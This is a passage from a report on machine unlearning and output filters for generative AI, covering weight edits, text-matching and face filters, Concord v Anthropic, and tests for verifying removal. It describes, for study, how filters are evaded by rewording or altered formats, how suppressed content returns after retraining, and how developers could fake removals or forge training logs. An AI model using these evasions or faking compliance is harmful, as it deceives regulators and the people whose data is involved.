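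The edited model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but wrongly. Wrong answers do no harm when the author is invented, though a courier who asked a model edited this way for Susan's number might get a stranger's. Training the model to reply "I don't know" avoids this, but Zhang and colleagues found that such models also gave that reply to commonsense questions.

### Scrambling internal representations

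Another approach works inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called a representation, to the next. A method called representation misdirection pushes the representations of unwanted text towards a random direction, so that later layers have little to work with. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives a loss of this form:

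loss = ‖h_new(unwanted text) − c·u‖² + λ ‖h_new(other text) − h_old(other text)‖²

Here h is the representation at a chosen layer, u is a random direction and c sets how far to push h in that direction. The first term scrambles the model's representation of the unwanted text. The second keeps its representation of other text close to the original model's, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

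Researchers developed the method to suppress dangerous knowledge. An early version in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) pushed the model's representations towards those of a novice rather than in a random direction. It cut a 7-billion-weight model's score on multiple-choice biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

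Suppressing a topic may be easier than suppressing particular facts. In tests on TOFU, *EvoMU* (2026) found that representation misdirection kept the model useful but left too much information about the targeted authors. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports more encouraging results with a method that redirects representations while the model runs, without changing the weights. The researchers developed it for memorized facts, then applied it to cybersecurity knowledge. The model's cybersecurity score fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. They suggest that removing memorized facts and controlling abilities share a mechanism.

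This is some of the best technical evidence for a shared mechanism. But the method only changes the model's outputs, so it would not help a developer in a court that looks for copies in the weights.

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by their intended effect. It classes NPO as an attempt at removal and representation misdirection as suppression. It also cites growing evidence that methods meant to remove information may only suppress it. A developer who uses NPO should therefore not claim to have deleted the information without further proof.

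### Passing one test and failing another

A single score can hide these differences, so Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight methods on several measures. In one experiment they trained a model on BBC articles that were too recent to be in its original training data, then tried to make it forget some of them. They checked whether the edited model could continue those articles word for word or answer questions about them, whether an outsider could tell that they had been in the training data, and whether the model could still answer questions about the other articles.

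| Model | Word-for-word text | Facts in the articles | Privacy leakage | Facts in other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| NPO alone | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO plus training on other articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO plus a penalty for changing on other articles | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

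All scores except privacy leakage measure overlap with the correct text, out of 100. The retrained model scores above zero because even a guess shares some words with the right answer. Privacy leakage should be within 5 points of zero. A large negative score means the model still assigns the articles unusually high probability. A large positive score means it assigns them unusually low probability, which also reveals that they were in the training data.

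NPO used alone passed the first two tests by wrecking the model. Zhang and colleagues had found it much more stable, but they tested it on TOFU, and that whole collection is less than a fifth as long as the articles Lee and colleagues tried to remove.

The version with extra training almost eliminated word-for-word copying, but the model could still answer many questions about the articles. That might satisfy a newspaper with a copyright claim over its wording, but it would not satisfy someone whose illness was reported in one of the articles, because the model could still disclose it.

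Lee and colleagues also removed four batches of articles one after another, and the models became much less useful as the removals accumulated. A developer that edited the same model every month to meet new erasure requests could expect the same problem.

Later work has improved the methods without removing the conflict. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on ten measures. A variant of NPO ranked first, though the paper cautions that the ranking procedure has limitations. It also tested the measures on 30 models trained with certain facts and 30 trained without them. Given one model of each kind, a word-overlap score identified the one trained with the facts only 79% of the time, so small differences in such scores mean little.

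*EvoMU* (2026) reported that its own method better balanced removing information with preserving the model, but several rival methods either damaged the model or removed too little. *K-Bench* (2026) objects that the standard tests measure only one output channel, so a model that refuses to answer can get an excellent score on TOFU even if the information can be recovered another way.

Researchers still use both tests, as in *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026). But in TOFU and MUSE, they add the target text in a short final round of training and then try to remove it. Susan's sentence would have gone in during the main training, among trillions of other tokens, so success on these tests is weak evidence that the same edit would remove her sentence. *Forget What Comes Next* partly addresses this by also testing a model that learned the targeted knowledge during its main training.

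### Forgetting a person by design

Developers can prepare a model in advance for requests to forget particular people. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes attaching a separate memory to a model that classifies pictures, for example by age group. The memory holds one entry per person, summarizing that person's photographs. When someone asks to be forgotten, the developer deletes their entry and briefly retrains the model, using one photograph of the person and data about everyone else. Handling a request this way was up to 54.8 times faster than full retraining.

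Deleting an entry is much easier to document than adjusting millions of weights. But the person's photographs also shaped the main model, and Fan and colleagues say that their results do not formally guarantee complete removal. The developer must also build the memory before the first request arrives, which creates a file of sensitive information about everyone in it. The experiments do not show whether the method would work for an image generator.

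### What an edit achieves in law

Under likeness law, the goal is to stop the model from producing a person's likeness, and a weight edit can come close for famous people. UCE almost eliminated images of the ten celebrities in Moon and colleagues' tests. It would do little to protect the teacher in the diet-pill video, since a user can upload her photograph. And if an actor licenses her face to one studio, the developer has to run a separate, unedited copy of the model for that studio.

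Editing a model's weights can stop it drawing a copyrighted character, which deleting files from its training data often can't. But erasing Pikachu might also make the model much worse at drawing Mickey Mouse, even if the developer has a licence for Mickey. Erasing an artist's style is the standard demonstration of concept erasure, but copyright doesn't protect a style as such, so erasing one usually goes further than the law requires.

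For books and lyrics, an edit that makes the model very unlikely to reproduce any passage should satisfy a rule about outputs, but it is a riskier way to comply with the Munich rulings than retraining.

Under the GDPR, one advantage of an edit over a filter is that it can make Susan's number harder to extract, even for someone with direct access to the weights. That might be enough for erasure, but the MUSE results show that an edit may block the original sentence while leaving the fact in the model, or make the sentence so improbable that a membership test reveals it was in the training data. An edit also doesn't provably delete the data.

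An edit suits Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint better, because a developer could use the chatbot's false murder story as a bad example for NPO.

The technique is weakest for child sexual abuse material. It does nothing about illegal images in the training files. Concept erasure needs only words, but in step 2 of each update the model partly generates what it is being trained to stop generating, so aiming it directly at this material could amount to producing it or attempting to. The developer would have to erase a lawful ingredient such as nudity instead, and in Moon and colleagues' tests, the edits left more behind for unsafe content than for anything else. For obscenity, the same edit could support a company's own ban on explicit images, but it would also affect medical pictures and art.

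### When the weights are public

An edit has an advantage over a filter because it is part of the weights that users download. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter, which users could easily switch off because they had the code. An edit also keeps working when another company runs the model, which helps a developer meet the EU code's commitment on outputs.

Gandikota and colleagues went further in 2023, writing that even someone with the weights could not circumvent their edit, and that the edited model was therefore safe to distribute. This was too optimistic, because suppressed content has often returned after further training, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) confirm in another review titled *SoK*.

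Whether users can undo the edit matters more under some laws than others. The NO FAKES bill's safe harbour could still protect the developer if a user undid the edit and made a replica, but a copyright owner could argue that text which returns so easily never left the weights. A European data-protection regulator may expect stronger evidence for a model with released weights than for one on the developer's own servers. For abuse material, the edit is meant to stop the people who have the strongest motive to undo it.

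Nor can a developer edit the copies that people have already downloaded.

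## Blocking prompts and outputs around the model

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and use filters. An input filter checks the prompt before the model runs, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarizes a July 2025 meeting at which academic researchers explained unlearning to data-protection regulators. The researchers agreed that developers were not yet routinely retraining models or editing weights to remove information, and that most used filters instead.

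A developer can add a filter to a finished product, adjust it when the law changes, and lift it for a customer who has a licence.

### What each filter compares

The simplest filter is a prompt rule, often an instruction that the developer adds to every conversation, such as "do not reproduce song lyrics". It doesn't compare the prompt or output with anything and works only if the model follows it, so a cleverly worded prompt may get round it. A firmer rule uses ordinary code to refuse a whole type of request, as when OpenAI's Sora refused uploaded photos of real people.

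A filter that checks the prompt or reply for listed names is a little more precise. It takes little compute and works well when users ask for a film star by name, but it also affects other people with the same name, as ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer" showed.

Text matching checks the model's reply for long runs of words that also appear in a stored collection of protected text. It suits books, lyrics, computer code and phone numbers.

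For pictures and video, a program can compare each file's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from known files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual fingerprint, such as PhotoDNA, changes only slightly after small edits. PDQ, an open-source fingerprint from Meta, has 256 bits, and programs usually treat two pictures as a match if at most 31 bits differ. But a newly generated picture won't match the list unless it closely copies a known one.

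New pictures therefore need a classifier. *Declaration of Jared Kaplan* (Kaplan, 2024), a sworn statement by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a classifier as a model that sorts material into set groups, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and produces only a score or label. One classifier might score how likely a picture is to be sexual. A face-recognition program instead turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the one stored for a particular person. In both cases the developer has to choose a cut-off.

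| Filter | What it compares | Legal demand it fits best | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rule | Nothing, or the type of request | Bans on a kind of edit, such as nudification | Rewording, if the rule is only an instruction |
| Name list | Words in the prompt or reply | Likeness or erasure requests about a named person | Descriptions, misspellings and uploaded photos |
| Text matching | The reply and a collection of text | Copyright in text, and phone numbers | Paraphrases and altered copies |
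| Fingerprints | A file and a list of known files | Known CSAM and repeat uploads of reported images | Newly generated images |
| Classifier | A score and a cut-off | New CSAM, faces and copyrighted characters | Whatever scores below the cut-off |

### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose a service produces 10 million outputs, of which 1 in 100,000 is unlawful. Its filter catches 99% of the unlawful outputs and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the lawful ones.

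| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful outputs | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Lawful outputs | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The filter misses only one unlawful output, but only about 1% of the outputs it blocks are unlawful, because violations are so rare. If 1 output in 1,000 were unlawful, the same filter would correctly block 9,900 outputs and wrongly block 9,990, so about half of its blocks would be correct. To match that when only 1 in 100,000 is unlawful, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

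For child sexual abuse material, blocking 101 lawful pictures to stop one illegal picture is an easy choice. Most people whose holiday scene the filter blocks can ask for another. The same tradeoff looks poor for copyright. The owner of a novel loses little from one copied page and can sue for damages, while the 101 people whose replies were blocked may have been quoting a book to criticize it.

A developer can turn this into a rule for setting the cut-off. Let H be the number of lawful outputs it would give up to stop one unlawful output, and let p be the probability that a particular output is unlawful. Blocking is worthwhile if p × H is greater than 1 − p, which means

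p > 1 / (H + 1).

If H is 10,000 for abuse material, the filter should block anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being illegal. If H is 10 for copyright, it should block only when that chance exceeds about 9%. These values of H are illustrative, but they put the two cut-offs about 900 times apart, so a single setting can't serve both.

Likeness law adds a problem that no cut-off can solve, because an output's lawfulness depends on its purpose, which a program can't determine from a face. If 20,000 of the outputs show a certain politician and 15,000 of those are satire, news or commentary, a face classifier that recognizes her 99% of the time will block 14,850 lawful outputs. None of these counts as a false alarm in the classifier's test results, because each picture does show her. Improving the classifier would block even more of them.

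Even for abuse material, a developer may need separate score thresholds for blocking and reporting. A US provider must report apparent CSAM once it becomes aware of it. But if the provider in the example reported everything the filter blocked, the police would get about 101 mistaken reports for every correct one. It makes more sense to block at a low score and have a trained person review high-scoring cases before reporting them, though the reviewer would then have to see the pictures.

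The 99% figure also comes from a test on particular material, which doesn't represent how people behave when they want forbidden output. They can also keep trying, as they can when extracting a passage from a book. If a filter misses 1% of attempts, 69 independent attempts give an even chance of getting at least one past it. In practice a determined user does better, because a wording that works once will often work again.

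### GitHub Copilot's matching filter

The best-documented text-matching filter is the one in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose models were trained on publicly available code. Programmers publish much of that code under licences that permit reuse on conditions, such as naming the author. In June 2022 GitHub let users block any suggestion that matched at least 150 characters of public code (about two or three lines), ignoring spaces and line breaks. A much shorter limit would catch routine lines that many programmers have written independently.

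Later that year, GitHub acknowledged in *Preview* (2022) that blocking did not suit every case and promised to show users where similar code came from. GitHub (2023) then began testing a version that lets users either block matching suggestions or see them along with every public repository (a project's collection of code) that contains the match. A programmer can then read the licence, name the author, or leave the code out.

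According to GitHub's current documentation, the filter compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of the site's public repositories. Typically, less than 1% of suggestions match. GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, so the filter can miss recent code. The index also excludes private repositories and code published outside GitHub. GitHub's *Find matching code* mentions products that do not support blocking.

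The 1% figure doesn't show how often Copilot infringes copyright, because some matches are too ordinary for copyright to protect and many licences allow the copying. The figure also doesn't measure what the filter misses. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, tells customers that the models "do not contain any code". That claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence that models memorize text, and a low match rate doesn't prove it, because a model may contain code that few users ask for.

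A filter can do more than block output, as Copilot's does when it tells the user about a match. Such a notice makes sense when a licence can make the copying lawful. It would be useless for abuse material, and it would harm Susan by pointing people to the page that lists her phone number.

### Why exact matching leaves near-copies

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested the idea behind such filters by building an ideal one, which stopped a language model from ever producing a passage that exactly matched its training data. The model still leaked memorized information when they changed the prompt slightly to ask for the text in a different style, and sometimes when they left the prompt unchanged.

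A filter that blocks runs of 25 identical words will miss a copy with every twentieth word changed, although 95% of the words are the author's. Users can also evade it by asking for text in capital letters or for a number spelled out in words. Developers can catch some of these tricks by converting text to a standard form before comparing it. They can also block shorter runs or use a classifier that looks for similar meaning, but the filter will then block more quotations and summaries.

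Models and safeguards have changed a great deal since 2022, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues could still extract copyrighted books from some commercial chatbots in 2026.

### The agreement in Concord v Anthropic

The most detailed public agreement on filters concerns song lyrics. In October 2023, Concord, Universal, ABKCO and related music publishers sued Anthropic over the lyrics of 500 songs, since reduced to 499. They asked the court for an early order requiring Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics, which both sides call guardrails, and to stop training new models on the publishers' lyrics.

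Kaplan's statement shows why a company might accept a demand to filter songs but fight a demand to remove them from training. By August 2024 Anthropic had built filters for the 500 songs. According to Kaplan, removing the same songs from future training data would be very burdensome because lyrics can appear anywhere on the web, and removing them from a finished model would require at least retraining it. The publishers also claimed to own millions of other songs, and Kaplan understood that they had refused to provide the exact lyrics. Not having those lyrics would be a problem for a matching filter too.

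The two sides settled the first demand in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which the judge, Eumi Lee, signed on 2 January 2025. It works like this:

1. Anthropic keeps its guardrails on current models and products, and applies similar ones to the input and output of new ones.
2. It may change them if this does not "materially diminish" how well they work.
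3. If the publishers think the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic in writing.
4. Anthropic must investigate, then explain in detail when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it will not.
5. The publishers can ask the court to step in quickly.

Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement covers whole or partial lyrics of any song the publishers own or control, and works derived from them, so it goes well beyond the songs in the lawsuit. But it sets no error rate and requires no particular technique. If Anthropic changed a filter to catch 97% of lyrics instead of 99%, misses would triple, and the two sides could still dispute whether the change was material.

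In March 2025 Judge Lee refused the order on training. Sookman (2025), in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*, gives two main reasons. The publishers had not shown that training caused them irreparable harm, and their list of songs was "seemingly ever-expanding", which would make an order hard to enforce. A growing list also makes a filter harder to maintain, but the operator can add a song to the filter without changing the model, whereas excluding a song from the training data after training has finished means training the model again.

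The two sides disagree about how well the guardrails worked. Kaplan stated that they were largely effective even before the lawsuit, citing a user, apparently connected with the publishers, who asked for the lyrics of "Chasing After You" and got only a summary. Kaplan also understood that the publishers had not pointed to any new infringing output since Anthropic strengthened the guardrails. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) claims that the publishers' investigators got exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs. These accounts are compatible if most of the copying predates the stronger filters. The publishers add that Claude sometimes produced lyrics that the user had not specifically requested. If so, Anthropic would have to check Claude's replies as well as users' prompts.

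### How US judges have treated filters

The most favourable ruling for filters is the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The judge compared Anthropic's filters to the limits Google placed on its book-search service, which showed users only snippets of each book. Both companies held whole works, and the limits stopped their services from becoming substitutes for buying them.

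The ruling doesn't establish that the filters worked. The authors never alleged infringing outputs, so the judge had no need to examine error rates or near-copies. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the music publishers suing Anthropic argue that *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta* don't apply to them, because the authors in those cases showed no infringing output. The publishers also say that Anthropic added its copyright guardrails only after they sued.

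According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic replies that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them, that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs, and that in any case the infringer is the person who writes the prompt. Judge Lee heard the arguments on 21 October 2026 and had not ruled by 24 October.

At that hearing, Judge Lee suggested that AI-made "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. If the court adopts that view, a filter that blocks every reply containing a few lines of a listed song would suppress some lawful writing. But the boundary is still unclear. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that Judge Lee complained at another hearing about the lack of clear answers on which categories of output the case involves.

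A filter can also become evidence against the company that runs it. Under US law, a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it knows about it. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that Judge Lee at first dismissed the publishers' claim of contributory infringement against Anthropic, partly because they had not shown such knowledge. The publishers then revised their complaint, alleging that the guardrails notified Anthropic whenever a user asked for their lyrics and that the company had studied cases in which the guardrails failed.

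In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), Judge Lee found that these allegations made Anthropic's knowledge plausible. Anthropic called them "not true", but a judge has to accept a plaintiff's factual claims on a motion to dismiss. The court may never test them, because Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the publishers had dropped the claim. Even so, a company that logs its filter's failures should expect a court to ask what it did about them. Keeping no logs to avoid that question would be a mistake, because the company would then have no way to find and fix the failures.

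### Filters stay with the operator

The developer of a hosted chatbot can pass every reply through its filter, including replies to business customers who use the model through a programming interface. People who download an open-weight model can leave the filter out. The licence can require the filter, but people who want illegal pictures will ignore that requirement.

Some filters are hard to pass on even to users who want them. To copy Copilot's filter, a company would need to build and maintain an index of all the public code on GitHub. A face filter would need everyone's stored face data, which the original developer should not hand out with the model. Developers can release smaller filters, such as a classifier for sexual images, as ordinary files. These help honest companies that build products on the model, and many duties about outputs fall on those companies.

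### Keeping a record of what to block

Filters other than prompt rules and general classifiers need a stored reference to whatever they block. This works fairly well for abuse material because hotlines hold the images and give developers only fingerprints. Developers can check their files against these fingerprints without possessing or viewing the images.

For copyright, the reference that the filter checks replies against may be another copy of the work. The judge in *Bartz* noted that neither side had raised any copies used for the filtering software, and left the issue aside. An owner who asks for a block can give permission for that copy. The developer can also store hashes of short overlapping runs of words instead of readable text. The filter then hashes each run in a reply and looks for it in the stored list, but this catches only exact matches.

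Personal data is the awkward case because a list that blocks Susan's phone number has to include it, perhaps alongside the numbers of other people who especially value their privacy. An apparent solution is to store a hash of the number instead. The filter can hash any ten-digit number in a reply and check for a match, and nobody can read the number directly from the hash.

But there are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers. A single graphics card can compute billions of ordinary hashes per second, so someone who stole the list could hash every possible number and recover hers within seconds. Three changes would help:

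- **A slow hash.** If each one takes a tenth of a second, trying every number takes about 32 years on one processor. On a thousand processors it takes less than 12 days.
- **A secret key.** If the hash depends on a key that the developer stores separately, a stolen list is useless without the key. The developer can still test any number, so the list probably remains personal data in its hands.
- **A shortened hash.** If the developer keeps only 20 bits, there are about a million possible values, and roughly 9,500 different phone numbers share each one. A thief can't tell which of them is Susan's.

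Shortening the hash makes the filter less accurate. With 1,000 people on the list, the filter would block about 0.1% of all other phone numbers, including those of shops and hospitals. This is the same false-alarm rate as in the earlier example. A longer hash would block fewer unlisted numbers but reveal more about the people on the list.

Keeping a minimal record may be lawful. The UK's data-protection regulator advises companies to keep a suppression list of people who object to marketing, because a company that deleted all their details might obtain them again and contact them. California likewise allows a business to keep a confidential record of deletion requests. A European developer could argue that it needs Susan's hash for a similar purpose, if it uses the hash for nothing else. The argument is stronger if the developer has also deleted her number from the training files, since the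 list would then catch copies it had missed.

Hashing doesn't help much with Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint, because a chatbot could tell the false murder story in many different wordings. A filter would need his name and some description of the accusation, and that record would itself link him to the murders.

Faces are even harder to block because different photographs of the same person produce different cryptographic hashes. The filter therefore needs face data that it can compare approximately. Under the GDPR, data used to recognize someone by their face is biometric data, which a company generally can't use without explicit consent or another specific exception. The teacher in the diet-pill video might consent to a block on her face, but to find her, the filter would have to scan the faces of everyone else whose picture passes through the system, who haven't consented.

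## Showing that a removal worked

A developer that has filtered, edited or retrained its model still has to convince others, such as Susan, a regulator or a judge, that the removal worked, and few of them will ever see the training data. If the model recites Susan's number, the removal clearly failed. A test that doesn't produce the number is much harder to interpret, because the tester may have used the wrong prompts or stopped too early.

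The kinds of evidence below run roughly from weakest to strongest support for a claim that data no longer influences the weights. A developer that only has to meet the non-output standard can rely on the weakest kind if it runs enough tests.

### How much a clean output test shows

In an output test, someone sends the system prompts that might bring out the forbidden material and counts the failures. Suppose there are none in n trials. If the true failure rate is p, a clean run has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of

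(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n.

The tester can then state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

The bound holds only for prompts like those in the test. Trying 30 prompts 100 times each gives 3,000 trials but little information about a 31st prompt. If a developer fixes every failure and then reruns the same prompts, a result with no failures is also weak evidence about new ones. More trials also won't reveal failures that the scoring program can't recognize. A program that looks only for digits, for example, will miss a phone number spelled out in words.

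*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted output, even if it never did so in the test. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so the researchers could extrapolate from a small test to a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test prompts resemble real ones, but a user trying to get around the safeguard will look for prompts that don't.

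Many published unlearning tests check only one answer per question, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, whereas chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random. If 2% of a model's randomly sampled answers contain the secret, the test's one answer may look clean, but the chance of at least one leak in 64 sampled answers is about 73%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore recommends sampling repeatedly and reporting an upper bound on leakage.

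In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) scored the most revealing of k sampled answers and found that almost every unlearning method they tested leaked more as k grew. One question concerned a BBC article about a Polish bus route, number 666, that was getting a new number. After unlearning with negative preference optimization, the model's most probable answer was nonsense, but one of 64 sampled answers contained the correct number, 669. So did one of 64 answers from a model retrained without the article, perhaps because 669 is a natural guess after reading 666. A tester who counts any leak as a failed removal would therefore have failed the retrained model too.

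### Extraction tests

Someone with access to the weights can compute a phone number's probability directly from the token probabilities, as researchers have done for passages from books. This can reveal traces that output tests miss. Suppose an edited model gives Susan's number with probability one in ten million. Three million output trials would probably never produce it, yet it would still be a thousand times likelier than a random number. An attacker with the weights who knew her area code could rank the ten million remaining candidates by probability and might find hers at the top.

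The probability that a model produces the removed content depends on the prompt, so it can be low after "Susan's phone number is" and still high after the same words in Spanish. A thorough tester of an open-weight model should also train it a little further and measure again, because suppressed content has often come back that way.

### Membership tests

A membership test estimates whether a particular item was in the training data. The tester usually measures the probability the model assigns to a text and compares it with the probabilities of similar texts, or with the probability assigned by a reference model that wasn't trained on that text. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should judge these tests by how many training items they identify at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. A test with good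 average accuracy may be unable to identify any single item with confidence.

Membership inference tests give weak results on language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) scaled up one of the strongest tests to models with a billion weights. In practical settings, its chance of ranking a random example from the training data above a random one that wasn't in it stayed below 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

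Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ruled out the usual flaws in reference models as an explanation. They reran the final training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer had published the training data and its order. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The developer's original run served as a near-perfect reference model because it was trained on the same data except at the replaced positions.

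Even with this twin for comparison, the main test caught only 3.8% of new documents that the model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If a regulator started with a 50% probability that a document was in the data, a positive result would raise it to 79%, while a negative result would lower it only to 49%. The best variant, which used a separate threshold for each type of source, caught 31.4%, and a negative result from it would still leave the probability at 41%. A negative membership test is therefore almost no evidence that an item that occurred once has been deleted.

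But the test caught most papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. It also had an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection as a whole when given 13 matched pairs. A newspaper with thousands of articles can therefore learn much more from these tests than Susan can, if it also has comparable articles that the model never saw.

Near-copies cause a different error, in which a membership test flags articles that were not in the training data. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) studied news stories that several websites had published in slightly different versions. A test set to a 1% false positive rate flagged 99.7% of articles that were absent from the fine-tuning data but had near-copies in it. Deduplicating the data and retraining did not solve the problem, because looser copies remained.

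How serious this is depends on the complaint. If a newspaper wants its wording removed from the model, the alarm is useful because another site's copy is still there. But if the newspaper accuses the developer of scraping its paywalled site, the same alarm may wrongly implicate the developer.

### What a claimant can prove with a planted number

A claimant also has trouble estimating how often a membership test gives false alarms. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, point out that an estimate would require training the same large model without the disputed work, which an outsider can't do. Comparing the work with unpublished alternatives doesn't solve the problem. They imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could have published "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". A model trained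 on no Harry Potter books would still assign the real title a far higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia entries and news stories about the series.

Their solution is to plant something random before publication. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article. Later it computes how probable the model considers every possible number and looks at the rank of the real one. If the model never saw the number, or anything that depends on it, every rank is equally likely, so

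chance of a false alarm ≤ k / N

for a number among the top k of N possibilities. A place in the top 1,000 out of a billion would happen by luck at most once in a million times. The newspaper could repeat the test after the developer claims to have deleted its articles. But this helps only those who planned ahead, and a developer that strips hidden text from web pages will defeat it.

Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction of a long, distinctive passage as sound proof, since a model is unlikely to produce it by chance. GEMA used this kind of proof in Munich. By contrast, *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) finds that membership tests respond mostly to surface features of the text. A developer could therefore weaken the evidence against it by paraphrasing books before training.

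### Comparison with a retrained model

Exact unlearning means matching what retraining without the removed data would have produced, so the natural check is to compare the edited model with a retrained one. A developer that can afford to retrain could release the retrained model instead, but it can still test its method by making the comparison on small models.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turned this into a guessing game:

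1. Choose about half of a set of data batches at random and train a model on them along with the rest of the data.
2. Apply the removal method to the chosen batches.
3. Look only at the resulting model and guess which batches it was trained on and then made to forget, and which it never saw.
4. Repeat this many times and count the correct guesses.

If the removal worked, the guesses should be right about half the time. Accuracy well above that gives a lower bound on ε, which in certified removal limits how far a model may differ from a retrained one. Methods with a mathematical guarantee had very low bounds. Several common methods without such a guarantee, including gradient ascent, often had bounds above 50. At ε = 50, the two models' probabilities may differ by a factor of more than a billion billion, which is too large for the limit to guarantee anything.

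An audit like this can disprove a claim of removal but can't confirm it, because a better auditor might have guessed more accurately. It also tests the removal method rather than the particular model a company has released. Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran it on small images and Shakespeare's text, so the bounds may not apply to a large chatbot.

In the twin experiment on OLMo 2, scientific papers that the researchers had *not* inserted also became more probable in the new model, because it had trained on similar papers. That increase was larger than the extra effect of inserting a paper. Someone who compared the two models on one withheld paper might well have wrongly concluded that the new model had been trained on it.

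### Outputs can hide an unchanged model

All these tests are easier to fool if the tester sees only what the developer's system returns. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) faked removals from image classifiers in two ways. In one, they changed only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into an answer. In the other, they changed no weights and used a program that recognized the pictures in the deletion request and returned the kind of answer a model gives for pictures it has never seen. Output-based checks accepted the two fakes about 97% of the time.

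The second fake is essentially a filter. It would be a legitimate safeguard under a non-output standard, and it becomes deceptive only when the developer presents it as deletion.

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the internal representations of the original and edited models, on both the deleted items and similar items that the developer kept. This check rejected more than 99% of the fakes. It requires the developer to hand over both models with their inner layers exposed, and nobody has shown that it works on large language models. A change inside the model also doesn't prove that the deleted data no longer influences it.

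### Why the weights can't prove deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even access to a model's weights is not enough for a regulator to confirm that a removal worked, because different training data can produce the same weights.

The argument relies on the fact that a training program usually processes items in batches and shifts each weight by the average of the changes computed for each item. Suppose three items would individually move a weight by 2, 4 and 6 units. Together they move it by 4. A batch whose items would move it by 3, 4 and 5 also moves it by 4, so nobody can tell from the new weight which batch the program used. A real model has many weights, and the substitute batch has to match on all of them at once. But the averages of large batches tend to be alike, so close matches exist.

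A dishonest developer can exploit this by replacing every batch in its training log that contained Susan's sentence with a batch that has nearly the same effect. The weights don't change, but the log now records a training run without her data. A checker who repeats each step will get the recorded result, apart from tiny differences that computers produce anyway. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small model that recognizes handwritten digits. By sampling random batches and keeping the best match, they got differences of around one in a million.

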